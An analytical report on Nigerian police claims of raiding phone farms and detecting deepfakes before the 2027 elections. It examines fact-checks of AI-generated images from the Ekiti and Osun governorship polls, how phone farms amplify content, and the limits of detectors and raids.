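# Nigerian police action against AI deepfakes before the 2027 elections

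## The November 2026 announcement and the election it concerns

In November 2026, Nigeria's police said they were raiding phone farms and using software that they claim detects deepfakes with 99% accuracy. A phone farm is a set of phones or SIM cards that a few operators run together so that their accounts seem to belong to many separate people. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Nigeria holds a general election in January and February 2027, and the police want fewer deepfakes in circulation before people vote.

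There is little public evidence for the announcement. Ncube (2026), in *Nigeria Police Target AI Fakes Before Vote*, reported it on 12 November for The Rio Times, an English-language news site that mainly covers Latin America. Ncube presented the 99% figure as something the police "claim" and warned that "key gaps remain". No police statement or earlier news agency report has come to light, so it is unclear which officer spoke, where, and on what day.

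Other facts needed to judge the claim are also missing, including the detection tool's name, its maker, and whether it examines pictures, video, sound or all of these. A more serious gap is the lack of information about the test behind the 99% figure. Accuracy is the share of files in a given test that a tool labels correctly, so without knowing which files were used, nobody can say what 99% means for a clip on a phone in Kano. There is also no confirmed number of raids or arrests. For now, little can safely be said beyond the police's own claim that they are doing these things.

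### Deepfakes, AI-generated images and detectors

AI-generated images can mislead voters without being deepfakes, and they need not show a real person. Lois Ugbede, an editor at the Nigerian fact-checking platform DUBAWA, told Abiodun Jamiu of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that parties in the present campaign were already using inflated crowds to suggest a large following (*Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation*, allAfrica, 2026). A rally picture that a model has filled with extra supporters doesn't attribute false statements to anyone, but it misleads voters about how popular a candidate is.

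TechCabal's *Road to 2027* (2025), a column on election deepfakes, opens with a 2024 video in which President Bola Tinubu says he is a fan of Chelsea, the English football club. Such a clip is a deepfake if someone used AI to make or alter it, and a viewer may be unable to tell it from a real recording.

A detector is software that estimates whether AI made or altered a file, usually as a score from 0 to 100%. The score does not show whether the file's caption is true. This limitation matters a good deal for the kinds of falsehood that Nigerian officials say they fear.

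The two halves of the police announcement address separate problems. Detectors help establish where a file came from, while raids on phone farms target the means of spreading messages. A farm can spread a text rumour that involves no AI, and one person can post a deepfake from a real account. Success in one campaign would therefore be weak evidence of success in the other.

### The vote and the voters

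The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) runs Nigeria's federal and state elections. Nigerians elect their president and the National Assembly, the federal parliament, on 16 January 2027, and state governors and the state Houses of Assembly on 6 February, according to the calendar in allAfrica's *Nigeria: INEC, Police Warn Against Fake News* (2026), a story from the Lagos newspaper Vanguard. The votes are three weeks apart, so any dispute over the January results, real or manufactured, will still be fresh when people vote again. A few states elect their governors on a different timetable, including Ekiti in the south-west, where AI-generated images circulated around the June 2026 election.

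Tinubu is running for a second term on a platform of fighting insecurity and resolving the economic crisis. His main opponents are Atiku Abubakar, a former vice president, and Peter Obi. The same three men took the first three places in the 2023 presidential election, so years of their speeches and interviews are online and can supply the recordings needed to clone their voices.

Prompt News put the voter register at 110 million names on 6 October 2026, with the most in Lagos, Kano and Kaduna. INEC has created a division for AI, according to *2027: INEC deploys AI to detect electoral fraud, deepfakes* (Oyeyemi, 2026), which the site published the same day.

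TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it’s unprepared* describes a study for which SB Morgen Intelligence, a market and security research firm, surveyed 829 people. Most feared that AI would fuel political misinformation before the vote, but still relied on social media as their primary source of political news. If the firm drew its sample at random, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, which is small enough for a finding this broad. If it recruited people online, the sample overrepresents social media users, and the result applies less to towns and villages where fewer people have smartphones.

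WhatsApp messages are harder to find and check than public posts on Facebook or X, because they pass privately between contacts and groups and the service encrypts them so that only the sender and recipients can read them. The police or a fact-checker can run a voice note from a family group through a detector only after someone in the group hands it over. By then it may have gone through many other groups.

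Deepfakes that falsely linked candidates to terrorism circulated widely on social media before the 2023 election, according to the Deutsche Welle report on allAfrica. Techpoint Africa's *How AI could disrupt Nigeria's 2027 election* describes an audio recording, released a few days before that vote, in which Atiku and two former state governors, Aminu Tambuwal and Ifeanyi Okowa, allegedly planned to rig the result. The timing of such a release matters nearly as much as its quality, because people accused so close to a vote have little chance to commission an analysis of the recording, publish the result and persuade anyone who has already made up their mind.

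Bloomwit Africa, a communications advisory firm, calls 2027 the first Nigerian election with widespread access to generative AI tools. It argues that the cost of making a damaging fabrication has "collapsed" while detection and correction remain expensive, Financial Nigeria reported. The firm benefits when its clients are worried, so it has an incentive to overstate the threat. But its claim is consistent with the existence of deepfakes in 2023, because more people can now make convincing ones, and more cheaply.

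Trust in the election system was already weak. In 2023, poor mobile signals delayed the system that checks voters by fingerprint and face. Chibuike Mgbeahuruike, an election consultant at the Centre for Democracy and Development, told Deutsche Welle that there was a "low level of confidence" in the electoral commission. Because the machines failed in 2023, a forged message that a polling station has moved or that the machines are down is easier to believe.

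### The police chief and the cybercrime centre

Olatunji Disu heads the Nigeria Police Force as Inspector-General of Police. Nigeria's president, who is now a candidate, appoints the Inspector-General. This makes the detection campaign delicate, because police who declare a recording of a politician fake are judging campaign evidence, and the opposition will want to know whether they would judge both sides the same way. Disu seems aware of this concern. This Day's *2027 Polls* (2026) reported on 24 November that he had pledged police neutrality and protection for journalists.

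The Nigeria Police Force National Cybercrime Centre (NPF-NCCC) is the force's unit for online offences. Some of its recent work is unrelated to politics. In July 2026 the force announced 21 arrests in separate cybercrime investigations. allAfrica's *Nigeria: Police Arrest 21 Suspects* (2026), again a Vanguard story, describes the largest. The phone company MTN Nigeria had complained that someone was using its staff's login credentials to manipulate its billing and payment systems. Police said the suspects credited airtime to selected numbers, converted it into data bundles and distributed these to more than 2,000 prepaid lines. The estimated loss was about ₦7.7 billion.

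Nigerian police have also worked with foreign partners on a fraud case involving fake accounts. Britain's National Crime Agency says it worked with the Nigerian police and Meta, which owns Facebook, to target an alleged investment scam centre in the town of Agbor. The operation led to the arrest of seven men. They had allegedly impersonated cryptocurrency traders and posted fake praise to lure victims in Britain and the United States, possibly through hundreds of fake Facebook accounts.

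This experience should help investigators deal with phone farms, at least in part. If they can trace airtime across 2,000 prepaid lines, or link a bank of false profiles to a building in Agbor, they have skills they need to find people who run political accounts in bulk. The experience is much less useful for deepfakes. In the MTN case, a company came forward with a complaint and records of its losses, and nobody had to decide whether a voice was real. Disputes over election recordings are often entirely about whether the voice is real, and the politician on the tape, who is best placed to know, has a strong incentive to give whichever answer is convenient.

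### The warnings of November and December

Disu spoke about election falsehoods several times in the weeks after the Rio Times report. On 24 November, *IGP commends CJID, DUBAWA for exposing emerging threats to electoral integrity* (Mohammed, 2026) reported his keynote address to a conference of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), the Abuja organisation behind DUBAWA. Disu praised both for their work on AI-generated disinformation, coordinated campaigns, and foreign information manipulation and interference, meaning attempts from abroad to distort a country's public debate. Two days later, he attended a national conference on election security and repeated his commitment to a credible vote, according to *IGP Disu reaffirms commitment to credible 2027 polls at National Conference* (Ezekiel Obi, 2026).

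On 2 December, Suleiman (2026), in *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts*, reported a similar warning from INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan. He said that AI tools can clone voices, fabricate videos and produce synthetic documents in seconds, and that people routinely combine them with coordinated amplification on social media to sow confusion about voting procedures. Of the officials' warnings, his comes closest to connecting the two parts of the police announcement, in which somebody makes a fake and a network of accounts then makes it look as though everyone is talking about it.

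The commission and the police issued their warning together on 3 December, at a meeting in Lagos that the police held with the Crime Reporters Association of Nigeria. Florence Adenike Tadese, INEC's administrative secretary in Lagos, spoke for Amupitan. Her examples included fabricated audio messages announcing that a polling unit had moved or that the election had been postponed, deepfake videos, and unauthorised websites with fake results. She named one site, neis.ng, for circulating fake mock election results. According to the Vanguard report on allAfrica, the commission fears that such material will cause panic, keep voters at home and start violence before officials finish counting votes.

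Disu's list overlapped with hers but included more traditional forms of false information. He mentioned false reports of attacks on polling units, invented allegations of rigging, premature announcements of results, and old videos presented as new. He also listed doctored photographs, made-up statements by public officials, and false reports of attacks on communities, which he said could provoke reprisals along ethnic, religious and political lines.

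A detector would be of little use against most of the seven items on Disu's list. A good detector will score an old video of a burning polling station as genuine, because the recording is real and only its claimed date is false. A premature result is a number in a text message, with no image or audio to analyse. Only doctored photographs plainly require software that examines images, and even those may have been made with an ordinary editing program rather than AI. A detector could help with a made-up statement if someone delivers it in an official's cloned voice. It would also be more useful against INEC's example of a forged audio message about a polling unit, although the quickest check in that case is to ask INEC where the polling unit is.

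Vanguard's account of the Lagos meeting does not mention phone farms, detection tools or the 99% figure. The newspaper may have left these details out, so their absence does not show that the police have dropped the claim. Still, Disu was speaking to crime reporters about misinformation three weeks after the Rio Times report and six weeks before the vote, which would have been a natural occasion to name the tool or describe a raid.

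He mostly offered advice on reporting. He asked journalists to corroborate claims with independent sources, separate fact from opinion and correct errors promptly. This Day's *Nigeria: IGP to Journalists* (2026) quotes him warning against election coverage that "becomes a tool for inciting violence", and against sensational headlines based on unverified information. He acknowledged that the police could not keep the election safe alone, and called journalists critical partners. The partnership is awkward in one respect, since the same force can arrest people over false messages online.

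Disu also said that the damage from misinformation can be difficult to reverse even after someone has debunked it. If he is right, the speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose a forged voice note saying the election has been postponed reaches voters at seven in the morning, and an analyst correctly labels it a fake at four in the afternoon. The label may help a prosecutor later, but many of the people who believed the message will already have stayed at home.

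## The AI-generated images of the Ekiti election

Ekiti voted for a governor on 20 June 2026, about seven months before the presidential election. At a media forum in May, INEC commissioner Mohammed Haruna had called the vote "a critical rehearsal for the 2027 general elections" and warned of manipulated content and fake results, according to allAfrica's *INEC Enlists Media Against Fake News, Says Poll Critical to 2027 Credibility* (2026).

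Fact-checkers documented two AI-generated images on polling day. A Facebook user offered one as proof of massive turnout in Ado-Ekiti, the state capital. The other circulated on X with the caption "Ekiti people waiting to sell their votes". Both show anonymous crowds, so neither is a deepfake in the strict sense. Later coverage of the police campaign refers to one of them, but it is impossible to determine which.

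### The turnout image

The Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition, a group of organisations that check claims jointly during elections, examined the Facebook picture. According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, the coalition had 12 members at the time of the 2023 election, including Africa Check and RoundCheck. It had no donor, and three of its members paid for its work.

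*LIVE-CHECK* (2026), a page that the Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition updated during the vote, describes a three-step check of the picture. The checker found "characteristics consistent with AI-generated images" by eye, then ran the picture through several detectors. AI or Not returned a score of 99% and DeepAI 97%. A Google reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, found no source. The coalition rated the claim incorrect.

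The inspection by eye is hard to assess because the coalition did not say which characteristics it took as signs of AI generation. The two scores are better evidence, but both tools could make the same mistake if the companies trained them on similar collections of generated pictures. The coalition also wrote that it had used tools "such as" these two, so it may have used others that gave lower scores. Its statement that the picture was "99% AI-generated" is misleading, because the score does not measure how much of the picture is synthetic or how often the tool is right.

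The failed reverse image search is very weak evidence that the images were AI-generated, because a genuine photograph taken in Ado-Ekiti that morning and posted straight to Facebook would also have had no earlier copy to find. When a search does find an older copy with a different caption, that is usually enough to show that the image has been misrepresented.

The claim of massive turnout can also be checked without looking at the picture. Officials had encouraged the claim. Premium Times' *Deputy governor votes, hails massive turnout* (2026) reported that Ekiti's deputy governor, Funmilayo Afuye, had praised the turnout as encouraging, and Idowu (2026), in *Police chief hails “unprecedented” early voter turnout*, reported similar enthusiasm from a police chief. Anyone who had seen those headlines had some reason to believe the picture.

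Actual turnout was much less impressive. INEC counted 382,109 votes from 988,251 registered voters, a turnout of 38.7%, according to THISDAY's *Live Updates* (2026). Yiaga Africa, a civic group that observed about 250 sampled polling units, estimated turnout at between 34.1% and 38.2%. News Times' *Ekiti Poll* (2026) reports that Yiaga attributed the difference to INEC's apparent use of the 2022 voter register instead of the 2026 one, which has 1,059,360 names. Dividing the same votes by the newer register gives 36.1%, which is within Yiaga's range.

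The state-wide figure means that the Facebook user's broader point was wrong, and would have been even if the image had been a real photograph. It doesn't rule out a long queue in one part of Ado-Ekiti at some point that day.

### The vote-selling image

The fact-checking arm of the Centre for Democracy and Development (CDD), a research and advocacy group in the coalition, examined the picture on X. It shows a dense crowd in an orderly queue. The checkers relied on visual signs and context. CDD Fact Check's *AI-generated image claiming “Ekiti people waiting to sell their votes”* (2026) gives no detector score.

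They wrote that the faces were indistinct and repetitive, and that the crowd was unusually uniform. Its arrangement looked too smooth, with inconsistent depth and perspective. They saw no INEC officials, ballot boxes, accreditation materials or signs. They also found no report from observers, INEC or reputable media of people queuing to sell votes.

Unlike the coalition, CDD described the faults it saw, so anyone with the picture can look for them. Wrong perspective is stronger evidence than blurred, similar-looking faces, because a camera lens follows geometry that an image generator only imitates. Heavy compression can make the faces in a real crowd look blurred and alike, and pictures on social media have often been compressed several times.

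The missing ballot boxes are weaker evidence against the caption than CDD implied. They suggest that the picture does not show a polling unit, but people can be paid for their votes elsewhere, and CDD's own observers described payments in nearby rooms and buildings. The lack of any observer report is stronger evidence, because observers were looking for vote-buying that day and wrote about it in detail, and a large, orderly public queue would have been hard to miss. But it does not show that AI made the picture, because observers would also have had nothing to report if the picture were an old photograph from somewhere else. The finding that AI made it therefore rests on the visual signs alone.

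Vote-buying did take place during the election. The Centre for Democracy and Development's *CDD-EAC Preliminary Statement On the 2026 Ekiti State Off-Cycle Governorship Election* (2026) describes a polling unit in Ekiti's Gbonyin local government area where party agents reportedly directed people to a nearby room after they voted and paid them about ₦10,000. At another unit, voters indirectly confirmed their choice to party operatives, who signalled to accomplices to pay the voters. CJID's *Vote-Trading Is an Affront to Credible Democracy* (2026) reports offers of up to ₦15,000 a vote in Ikere. In Emure, agents handed out numbered vouchers that voters could exchange for cash later, away from the polling unit.

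The fake picture misrepresented a real problem. Observers described furtive, scattered vote-buying involving agents of more than one party, but the picture showed an open queue of willing sellers and no buyers. It also gave anyone who wanted to deny vote-buying something easy to discredit. On the same day, an X user claimed that the All Progressives Congress (APC), the party of President Tinubu and of Ekiti's governor, had no part in buying votes. The coalition rated that claim incorrect, citing a video from the news site Sahara Reporters, a report in the newspaper Punch and a resident who had witnessed vote-buying.

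### Other false claims, and the result

Of the four claims on the coalition's polling-day page, only the turnout picture was AI-generated. The others included the APC denial and photographs of branded gin sachets supposedly being used to buy votes in Ekiti. A reverse image search traced the sachets to a candidate's campaign in a 2025 by-election in Ibadan North, which is in a different state.

The remaining claim was about a video of unrest in the town of Isan-Ekiti. Observers confirmed that a police station, two tipper trucks and a bus that had brought police officers from Abuja had burned. The state's police commissioner said the trouble had started over a football match and had nothing to do with the vote. The coalition called the claim partly correct because the fire was real and only its cause was in dispute.

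*Pre-election LIVE-CHECK for Ekiti 2026 governorship election* (2026), by the Nigerian investigative newsroom ICIR, lists five more claims that the coalition checked before polling day. None involved AI, and two were correct. The misleading ones included a 2019 newspaper headline about a court ruling, which people shared on WhatsApp as if it concerned the election, and a photograph of people holding packets of semovita, a wheat flour, which actually showed APC supporters in Oyo State. RoundCheck (2026) published the nine checks together, and only the check of the turnout picture concerns AI.

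Fact-checkers choose claims that they can see and have some hope of checking, so the one-in-nine figure does not estimate how common AI fakes were. They may also miss many fakes. The SB Morgen Intelligence study found that they work mostly in English, although AI tools can now produce convincing material in Yoruba, TechCabal reported. Yoruba is the main language of Ekiti, and fact-checkers could easily have missed a cloned voice speaking it in a private WhatsApp group.

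Neither fact-check reports how far its AI image spread. CDD Fact Check's *Voters show off food items ahead of the governorship election* (2026) does give a figure for the semovita photograph. An X post that predates the photograph's false link to Ekiti drew more than 684,000 engagements. That number measures interest in the original story from Oyo, so it can't show how many people believed the false caption. It does show why reusing a real picture is attractive, since the picture already exists and has proved popular.

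The governor, Biodun Oyebanji of the APC, won a second term with 319,224 votes, 85% of the valid votes. Wole Oluyede of the People's Democratic Party (PDP) received 40,543 and Dare Bejide of the African Democratic Congress 12,872. Yiaga independently projected a share for Oyebanji between 83.9% and 87.1%, according to Arise News' *Yiaga Africa Validates Ekiti Poll Result, Flags Vote Buying And Turnout Discrepancies* (2026), so the declared result matches what officials counted at polling units.

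Nobody has shown that either image affected any voter. The winning margin was 278,681 votes, so two pictures posted on polling day are very unlikely to have changed the winner. They might have affected how much people trusted the result, but nobody has published a measurement of that.

### The disputed results in Osun

Neighbouring Osun State elected its governor on 15 August in a much closer contest. The sitting governor, Ademola Adeleke of the Accord Party, won with 511,067 votes to 444,815 for the APC's Bola Oyebamiji, Arise News reported. Oyebamiji accepted defeat three days after the vote, although the head of his campaign said the party disagreed with the result.

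On polling day the APC accused Accord members and supporters of circulating AI-generated results. Peoples Gazette's *Accord Party, Adeleke’s supporters circulating AI-generated governorship results* (2026) reported the statement by Kola Olabisi, an APC spokesman, who called the publication of the results "prearranged" and asked the police to punish those responsible. The APC said it had found that Accord politicians had used AI. As reported, the statement did not identify a particular result sheet or describe any test. Olabisi's main argument was that only INEC may declare results, which is a reason to distrust any unofficial tally but has no bearing on whether AI produced it.

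AI use was therefore not established, yet the online AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has an entry titled *AI-Generated Fake Election Results Cause Misinformation in Osun State*. The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the accusation to the APC, but the explanation below it presents the use of AI as a fact that "has directly led to harm to communities". Although a disclaimer says the page's contents are not the OECD's official views, a researcher who counted incidents from the database would still count a losing party's allegation as a confirmed case.

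Fact-checkers found at least one falsified result in Osun. It was an image of a Form EC8A, the sheet on which officials record a polling unit's votes, from Osogbo, the state capital. One post with a version of it drew over 125,000 engagements. CDD Fact Check's *Has the Viral Result of Polls in Osun Governorship Election Been Manipulated?* (2026) compared the image with the sheet on INEC's public results portal and found that someone had altered it. The check does not mention AI, and an ordinary photo editor would have been enough. The evidence is far better than any available for the two Ekiti images, because the checkers had the original.

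Another viral form was genuine. It showed Accord beating the APC by 120 votes to 81, supposedly at the polling unit of Gboyega Oyetola, a former APC governor. CDD Fact Check's *Did APC lose to Accord at former Osun governor Oyetola’s polling unit?* (2026) established that the form came from a different unit in the same area. At Oyetola's unit, the APC won 242 of 253 valid votes and Accord won none.

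False results also favoured the APC. While votes were still being counted, an X user announced that Oyebamiji had won. Dubawa's *#OsunDecides2026* (2026), which contains the coalition's 13 polling-day checks, notes that only about 60% of polling-unit results were on the portal at 6:10 that evening.

Only one of those 13 checks concerned apparently synthetic pictures. They purported to show the US president, Donald Trump, observing the election in the town of Ede. A tool called Fakeimagedetector gave a 100% probability that they were "computer-generated or digitally modified", a category that includes ordinary editing. The checkers found stronger evidence against the pictures on the White House's X account, which showed Trump carrying out engagements in the United States.

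### A crowd in Plateau State

By November, people were also disputing crowd pictures from the presidential campaign. Dada Olusegun, a media aide to Tinubu, posted an image on X that appeared to show a large crowd at the president's campaign event in Plateau State. Other users accused him of sharing an AI-generated picture, and one posted a video showing part of the same stadium empty, according to allAfrica's *Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally* (2026).

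The video is a reason to doubt the picture, but it cannot show that AI was involved, and the stands may have been fuller at another time or looked fuller from another angle. A detector might help, especially if investigators could get the original file. The case would be awkward for the police to take on because the man who posted the picture works for the president.

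## The police raids on phone farms

A phone farm hides who is behind a post and can make a picture or rumour look far more popular than it is. Tinubu's aide, by contrast, posted the Plateau crowd picture under his own name, so other users knew whom to challenge.

Police say they are raiding phone farms before the election, but no published report links a Nigerian police raid to political content. The raids whose details are public concerned fraud.

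### How a phone farm works

A phone farm is usually a room full of cheap smartphones on racks or tables, all charging and connected to the internet. Social media companies try to stop one person from opening many accounts, partly by checking phone numbers and devices. The operators use many SIM cards to get different numbers, and real handsets to make their logins look like those of ordinary users.

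The operators work the phones by hand or use software that repeats an action across many screens. When one account posts a message, the others quickly like, repost and comment on it. Operators once had to write every comment themselves or paste the same one repeatedly, which made the accounts easy to spot. A language model can now write a hundred versions in different styles.

This works because platforms such as Facebook, X and TikTok choose what to show people partly by predicting what they will react to. The ranking system treats a burst of early likes and replies as a sign that a post is interesting, and shows it to more users. Similarly, a phrase can enter the list of trending topics when many accounts suddenly use it. The farm's accounts need few followers, because if the burst succeeds, real users do most of the spreading. The tactic often fails, because platforms discount activity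 from accounts they suspect are fake, and a post with thousands of fake likes may have reached hardly anyone.

Reliable prices for Nigerian farms are hard to find. Operators have to buy handsets, which can be old or damaged, and then keep paying for data, electricity and wages. SIM cards are particularly hard to get in large numbers because Nigerian phone companies must link each one to a national identity number. Anyone running dozens of lines needs other people's identities or SIM cards registered in strangers' names. Those registrations can help investigators trace the supplier.

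Scam centres may use the same equipment. Their staff also run false accounts on many phones, but do so to win victims' trust and take their money. A paid influencer network needs no special equipment, because an organiser pays real people to post an agreed message from their own accounts, often to followers built up over years. Fully automated accounts don't need handsets either, since software can run them from a server in any country.

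A group could use the same phones to promote both fake investments and political candidates, so police who find a room full of handsets have to examine the accounts and messages before they can say what the phones were used for.

### What the documented raids concerned

The best-documented raid was on an alleged investment scam centre in Agbor, Delta State. The National Crime Agency reports seven arrests and the seizure of 26 phones, 42 SIM cards and a laptop on 13 January 2026. Ononye (2026), reporting for the Nigerian broadcaster AIT in *UK, Meta assist Nigeria to burst cross border online fraud syndicate*, gives the same town, number of arrests and equipment, so the two accounts describe one raid. Meta had supplied information that helped to identify the centre, where the group was allegedly also training young recruits for further fraud.

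If the suspects' hundreds of fake accounts numbered at least 200, the group had at least about eight accounts for every phone and five for every SIM card. A few phones can therefore run many fake accounts, so the number of phones police seize is a poor measure of how many accounts they have interrupted. The fake praise the suspects allegedly posted is similar to what a political phone farm would post for a candidate, but neither report of the raid mentions politics.

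A third source, INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests*, may describe the same case. It describes a Nigerian investment-fraud ring that recruited young people, and reports the removal of more than 1,000 fake social media accounts. The cases are similar enough that listing this one as a separate raid could count the Agbor raid twice.

In Asaba, also in Delta State, police arrested six men on 4 July and took 11 phones, a laptop, a tablet and a Mercedes. The National Crime Agency says the men are suspected of posing as celebrities to defraud people around the world. In *Nigeria Police Busts Cybercrime Syndicates, Arrests Suspects*, Okwanihe reported on a police briefing about three syndicates and 13 suspects for Voice of Nigeria, Nigeria's state-owned external broadcaster. Those cases involved alleged international fraud, identity theft and cryptocurrency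 scams. They may include the Asaba arrests and may overlap with the 21 arrests the force announced in July, so adding the figures together could count some suspects twice.

The equipment seized in an autumn arrest looks more like a phone farm. Abdulrasheed (2026), in *Police arrest man for alleged online fraud, recover 25 phones*, reported on 2 October that police had also recovered many SIM cards and bank cards from the suspect, who had almost as many phones as the seven in Agbor. But the alleged offence was again fraud, and Premium Times used the case to warn readers about online advertisements with seemingly legitimate offers. The bank cards also fit a scheme to collect money better than one to promote a politician.

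Later that month, The Rio Times' *Nigeria Arrests 9 in US-Backed Scam Sweep* (2026) reported that nine alleged online fraudsters had been arrested and that authorities could freeze US$11 million. In November, after the police announcement about phone farms, the force's Special Fraud Unit broke up what it called an internet fraud camp in Abeokuta, in the south-west. Ogunsemore (2026), in *Police dismantle internet fraud camp in Abeokuta, arrest 11 suspects*, reported that the unit had secured the remand of all eleven suspects. The headline mentions vehicles and charms among the recovered items.

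A large seizure of phones does not always mean that police have found a phone farm. In the MTN billing case, Pulse Nigeria's *Police arrest suspects in ₦7.7bn telecom data fraud* reported that police had seized more than 400 laptops and 1,000 phones. According to an account on allAfrica, these were stock in retail outlets that police regarded as proceeds of the crime.

INTERPOL's *More than 300 arrests as African countries clamp down on cyber threats* reports 130 arrests and 685 devices for Nigeria in an earlier operation. It also describes a South African case involving SIM boxes, machines that hold many SIM cards and can disguise international calls as local ones. A photograph of hundreds of seized SIM cards could come from that kind of fraud and have nothing to do with social media.

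The Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, an anti-corruption agency separate from the police, carried out the largest raid. It arrested 792 people in a seven-storey building in Lagos in December 2024. Class FM's *Nigeria investigates nearly 800 suspects arrested in massive cybercrime raid* says that 193 were foreigners, mostly Chinese, who were allegedly recruiting Nigerians for online fraud. The raid shows that Nigerian authorities can find and enter a very large centre, but it isn't evidence of a campaign against political accounts.

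Police have made at least one arrest over political AI content. OECD's *Suspect Arrested for AI-Generated Fake Voice Note of Nigerian President* (2026) describes a man accused of creating and distributing a false recording of Tinubu, but does not mention a phone farm.

The continued lack of a place name for any political raid is modest evidence that there have been few or none. The force readily publicises fraud raids, often including the number of phones, and would have good reason to publicise a successful election raid too. However, Ncube's report of the police announcement may refer to political raids that the force has not described publicly. Officers sometimes withhold details to protect an investigation, and local coverage can be hard to find.

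Alternatively, the police may be counting fraud raids as phone-farm raids. The Agbor case would fit this explanation, since a few people there allegedly ran hundreds of false accounts from a set of phones. The police would then be right that they are raiding phone farms, but the raids would be only weakly connected to the election. The police could settle most of the question by publishing the place and date of a raid, the accounts involved and examples of their political posts.

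### Paid political posting

There may be political influence operations to investigate even though no political raids have been documented. Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz (2026), in *Influence for Hire in Africa*, call paid influence a defining feature of African elections. They describe coordinated networks of influencers who manufacture political sentiment at scale, and say that economic need drives people into the work. If they are right, arresting some influencers will do little to reduce the supply, because others need the money too.

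The Centre for Democracy and Development has studied this market in Nigeria. The MacArthur Foundation, which has funded the centre, says the centre's report identified people who spread false claims and examined the economics behind their work. Africa Practice, a consultancy that sells political advice, expects much of the activity in the present campaign to go through influencers, unofficial pages and imitation news outlets, which would let candidates plausibly deny involvement.

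A case from July 2025 shows how little equipment is needed. Dubawa's *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria's 2027 elections* describes an image of Peter Obi having tea with Sani Abacha, the military ruler of Nigeria in the 1990s. An X account called Sarki posted it on the day Obi denied ever meeting Abacha. Eight days later, it had about 134,000 views, and a second account had added a video based on it. Fact-checkers found the content was AI-generated.

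Sarki's profile advertised a "Reputation builder and seller!", which suggests a business, but Dubawa did not report a payment for this post or name a client. Some of Obi's supporters blamed followers of Atiku Abubakar, also without proof. A similar picture placed Tinubu at the table with Abacha. Whoever was responsible, two accounts with their own audiences were enough to start the story, so a police raid looking for a phone farm might have found nothing.

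Unpaid supporters also make fakes. Before the 2023 election, videos appeared to show Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump endorsing Obi. Dubawa attributed these mainly to enthusiastic followers with only loose ties to Obi's campaign. Hannah Ajakaiye, a Nigerian journalist, also told the Institute for Security and Technology that some deepfakes in that election were meant to improve Obi's public image. Police have no organisation to dismantle when a supporter makes a deepfake at home on a single phone.

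### Foreign campaigns

Foreign governments and their allies also try to influence Nigerian opinion. Duerksen (2026) wrote in September, in *The Raging Information Battle in Nigeria*, that foreign actors were using manipulative operations to erode trust, deepen polarisation and shape how people understand the country's insecurity. He was writing for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Defense Department. The center's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)* page describes the aim as greater leverage over Nigeria's politics and economy.

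Russia features most often in this research. DFRLab's *The disinformation landscape in West Africa and beyond* (2023) cites an Africa Center count of 23 disinformation campaigns aimed at African countries since 2014, 16 of them with links to Russia. Ojeme's *Nigeria targeted in digital Russian influence campaign, says French intelligence report* says that Viginum, the French agency that investigates information manipulation, found that Nigeria was at the centre of a covert Russian campaign that uses AI. Viginum worked with the British foreign ministry and the European Union's diplomatic service.

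All these governments are rivals of Russia and have an interest in publicising its operations more than their own. But Nigerian researchers have found similar activity. Dubawa uncovered a network of X accounts, many of them active since 2022, that posed as ordinary Nigerians while praising authoritarian rule and promoting Russia. It based its conclusion on the accounts' messages, their timing and how closely they followed international events.

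Such patterns are better evidence of coordination than of who controls the accounts. Real admirers of Russia would also post after the same summit or coup, and might copy one another. To show that Moscow directed the accounts, investigators would need further evidence, such as payments, instructions or login records.

HumAngle's *Nigeria Is Facing An Information War In Its Own Language* describes TikTok networks that support the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, attack Tinubu, and accuse Nigerian politicians of backing insurgents. Some of the influencers and sympathetic media outlets are based in Nigeria. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that anti-democratic narratives had plenty of time to take hold before the 2027 vote.

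### What a raid can reach

Police can raid a phone farm if its phones and operators are in Nigeria. They may also be able to act against the local part of a foreign campaign. Dubawa describes a Russian "franchising strategy" in which organisers send guidelines and money to African residents and influencers, who produce the content. The organisers abroad would remain out of reach, but an arrest in Lagos or Kano could reveal who was paying.

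When the operators are abroad, Nigerian police need help from a foreign police force or a platform. Legit.ng's *AI Scams Evade Crackdown in Nigeria* describes a commercial case in which a Facebook page called Nigeria Daily Report promoted an apparently faked video of a Nigerian senator. The page's transparency information suggested it might be managed from Vietnam. A political page could also be run from abroad.

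Raids are also poorly suited to stopping private sharing. According to Dubawa, 95% of Nigerians who are online use WhatsApp. The app has no public ranking system for a phone farm to exploit. People forward messages to relatives, neighbours and members of their church or mosque, who trust the messages because they know the sender. By the time a claim is spreading this way, the people sharing it usually believe it. According to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) in New York, online falsehoods build on an established habit of passing rumours by word of mouth.

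A video from June 2025 spread partly in this way. It imitated a news broadcast and claimed that soldiers were guarding cattle in Yelwata, in Benue State, days after gunmen had killed more than 100 people there. A woman from the town saw it on Facebook and sent it to an acquaintance who checked such claims. It had moved from WhatsApp to Telegram before anyone established that it was a deepfake. If a phone farm first promoted the video, a raid that week might have identified the makers but could not have removed the copies people had already shared.

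A fact-checker told Deutsche Welle, in the report on allAfrica, that political parties were inflating their crowds. Campaigns can publish through official accounts, so police don't need to search for a hidden operator, but they do need to decide whether to confront a party.

Even a successful raid leaves the accounts on the platform's servers, and an accomplice with the passwords can log in to them from another phone. Existing posts stay up until someone deletes them. Police therefore need the platform to disable the accounts, which makes Meta's part in the Agbor case as important as the search of the building.

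### The case for raids

The best reason to raid a political phone farm is to collect evidence. Outside researchers can see, for example, that 50 accounts posted the same claim within ten minutes, but they usually can't see who asked for it. The phones may hold the instructions, the list of accounts and the record of payments. If candidates work through intermediaries, as Africa Practice expects, those records may be the only way to connect a smear with the person who ordered it.

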